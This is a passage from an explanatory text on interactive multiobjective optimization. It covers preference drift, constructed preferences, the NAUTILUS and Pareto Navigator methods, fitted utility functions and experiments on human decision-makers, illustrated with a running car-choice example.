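People may also change their minds as they learn what is possible, which researchers call preference drift. In their 2024 study, Shavarani and colleagues simulated this by pairing an objective that matters with one that doesn't and mixing their scores. If safety matters and comfort doesn't, the decision-maker judges each car after the change as if its scores were

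new safety = (1 − γ) × safety + γ × comfort

new comfort = (1 − γ) × comfort + γ × safety

γ ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete exchange of roles). The cars stay the same, and only the decision-maker's judgement changes. The table shows how someone who cares only about safety would then judge cars C and D.

| γ | C | D | Preferred car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | C |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 | C |
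| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | C |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 | D |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | D |

In the experiments, the simulated decision-maker ranked five solutions in each of nine rounds, and its preferences changed without warning in the third. The researchers compared keeping all old answers, discarding them after every round, and discarding them only when the latest ranking pointed to an objective that the search was not optimising.

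Discarding old answers after every round gave the worst results at every level of drift, because five ranked solutions are too few to learn from. Discarding them only after a detected change held up best as the drift became more severe. Detecting relevant objectives also raised the final utility on average, from 0.871 without detection to 0.893 when the search started with all objectives and could drop some.

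The trigger for discarding answers has two weaknesses. It would not go off if someone who has always cared about both lightness and safety came to care much more about safety, because both objectives are already active. It can also go off by chance. If six inactive objectives are irrelevant and unrelated to one another, and the threshold is 0.2, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them passes the test even though nothing has changed. A lower threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed changes.

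The 2024 study added 1% random noise to any objective whose value was the same in all the solutions shown, to stop the method from dropping objectives it had already optimised. This improved the results on DTLZ7 and the NK-landscapes but had little effect on DTLZ1 and DTLZ2. The remedy is odd because the noise is unrelated to the ranking and can keep the right objective only by luck. Recording which objectives mattered earlier would be more direct.

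### Preferences constructed while answering

Even if preferences drift, the decision-maker is still assumed to have a utility function at every moment. A more radical view, which Sun and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Slovic, is that people often have no ready-made preference between unfamiliar options and construct one when asked. The question, the options shown and their order then help produce the answer. On this view, neither group in the rent experiment was wrong, because there was no true midpoint, although the two groups' midpoints should have agreed.

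If this is right, a method should help people form a good judgement instead of trying to measure one. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) divides the process into a learning phase, in which the decision-maker explores the front and finds a region they like, and a decision phase, in which they settle on one solution. Several methods support this without fitting a utility function, including NIMBUS, with its classes of objectives, and Pareto Navigator, in which the decision-maker steers across an approximation of the front and can change direction at any time.

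The NAUTILUS methods are designed to avoid anchoring. Other methods usually start from a solution on the front, where every gain requires a loss, and a person who dislikes losses may hardly move from it. NAUTILUS starts from a deliberately bad point, so every objective can improve at once. For the four undominated cars, this point combines the worst score on each objective, which gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.5). Suppose the decision-maker wants lightness and safety to improve equally and plans four steps. The method then moves towards car B, and the first step covers a quarter of the distance, to (0.275, 0.275, 0.5).

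No car needs to have exactly these scores, as long as some car is at least as good on all three. B and D still meet this condition. A is not safe enough and C is not light enough, so the decision-maker can reach either of them only by going back. The trade-offs remain, but they appear as options that gradually disappear instead of as losses, which may make them easier to accept but also easier to overlook.

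There is little evidence on whether such methods lead to better decisions. Afsar and colleagues found that published tests of NAUTILUS, Pareto Navigator or NIMBUS alone were mostly demonstrations in which the researchers played the decision-maker. In one comparison, an expert in wastewater treatment learned more about the problem with a later version of Pareto Navigator than with a combination of methods that included NIMBUS, but this is one person's experience.

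### A function for settled judgements

People who form their preferences while comparing options can still end up with stable ones. An engineer who spends a week comparing car bodies may rank them consistently by the end, whatever they thought at the start. A utility function can summarise that ranking without implying that it existed beforehand. The function can also extend the ranking to thousands of designs the engineer has no time to look at, and colleagues can inspect the function and raise objections.

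Korhonen and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested 45 students who had made enough choices among the homes, and found that the choices of 39 fitted a simple function with separate weights for gains and losses. Of these, 19 fitted an ordinary weighted sum. But with five criteria, the function has ten weights to fit to only a few rounds of choices, so a good fit is not surprising. It is also not a utility function in the usual sense, because the value of a home depends on which home the student is comparing it with. The result suggests that the students' choices were fairly regular, but it does not show that they had a fixed ranking.

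The form of the function also matters. Of the 72 washing machines the students finally chose, 42 were like car B, undominated but never first under any weighted sum. For the homes, this was true of only four of 71 final choices, partly because few such homes were available. A weighted sum may therefore be too inflexible to represent even a settled judgement.

One can test whether a decision-maker's judgement has settled. Korhonen and colleagues recommend using several starting points, because the path can affect the final choice. If the decision-maker reaches about the same solution from car A as from car C, and gives the same answers when a few early questions are repeated at the end, the judgement is stable enough for a fitted function to describe. If not, more exploration will probably help more than a better model.

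### Experiments with people

Researchers have compared interactive methods on real people since the 1970s. In *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*, Wallenius (1975) had business students and managers plan production, stock and staffing for a fictitious company using the trade-off method of Geoffrion and colleagues, STEM, and trial and error. Trial and error performed well compared with the two formal methods, which suggests that much of the benefit of interactive methods can come from looking at solutions and trying again.

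Later experiments used other methods, problems and measures. In 1994, John Buchanan had 24 students try three methods on a production problem and a river basin problem. He recorded the time and number of rounds they needed, and asked how confident they felt, how easy each method was, and how well it captured their preferences. In other experiments, researchers counted how often people switched methods or asked which method they would use again. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the results do not give a single ranking of the methods.

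Afsar and colleagues reviewed 48 experiments on interactive methods, of which 30 involved human decision-makers. Eighteen of these had only one decision-maker, often an author of the paper, and experts in the problem took part in only four. Comparisons that used groups of people had become rare by the time of the review. A recent exception is a small study by Chen and colleagues, with 21 online participants and one medical expert.

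What people learn with one method carries over to the next, so researchers have to vary the order of the methods. Three methods can come in six orders, which leaves only four people per order in a group of 24. Using a new problem for each method avoids this, but some problems may suit a method better than others.

Participants also need to understand the problem and care about the result, and few experts have time to solve it repeatedly. Students are easier to recruit, but they may not care which production plan a fictitious company adopts. The Helsinki experiment dealt with this unusually well because the homes were real, many of the students were looking for one, and they knew they would get more details about the home they chose.

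The software can affect the results as much as the method does. Reports of nearly half of the 48 experiments did not mention a user interface, and none of the experiments measured how much the interface contributed to the result. A method may therefore do worse in a comparison only because its graphics were worse.

The quality of the solution is the hardest thing to measure, and a participant's satisfaction is only a weak substitute for it. Afsar and colleagues list 15 properties that a good interactive method should have, and researchers had measured only seven of them. They found no experiment that had checked whether a method missed a solution the participant would have preferred to the one they chose.
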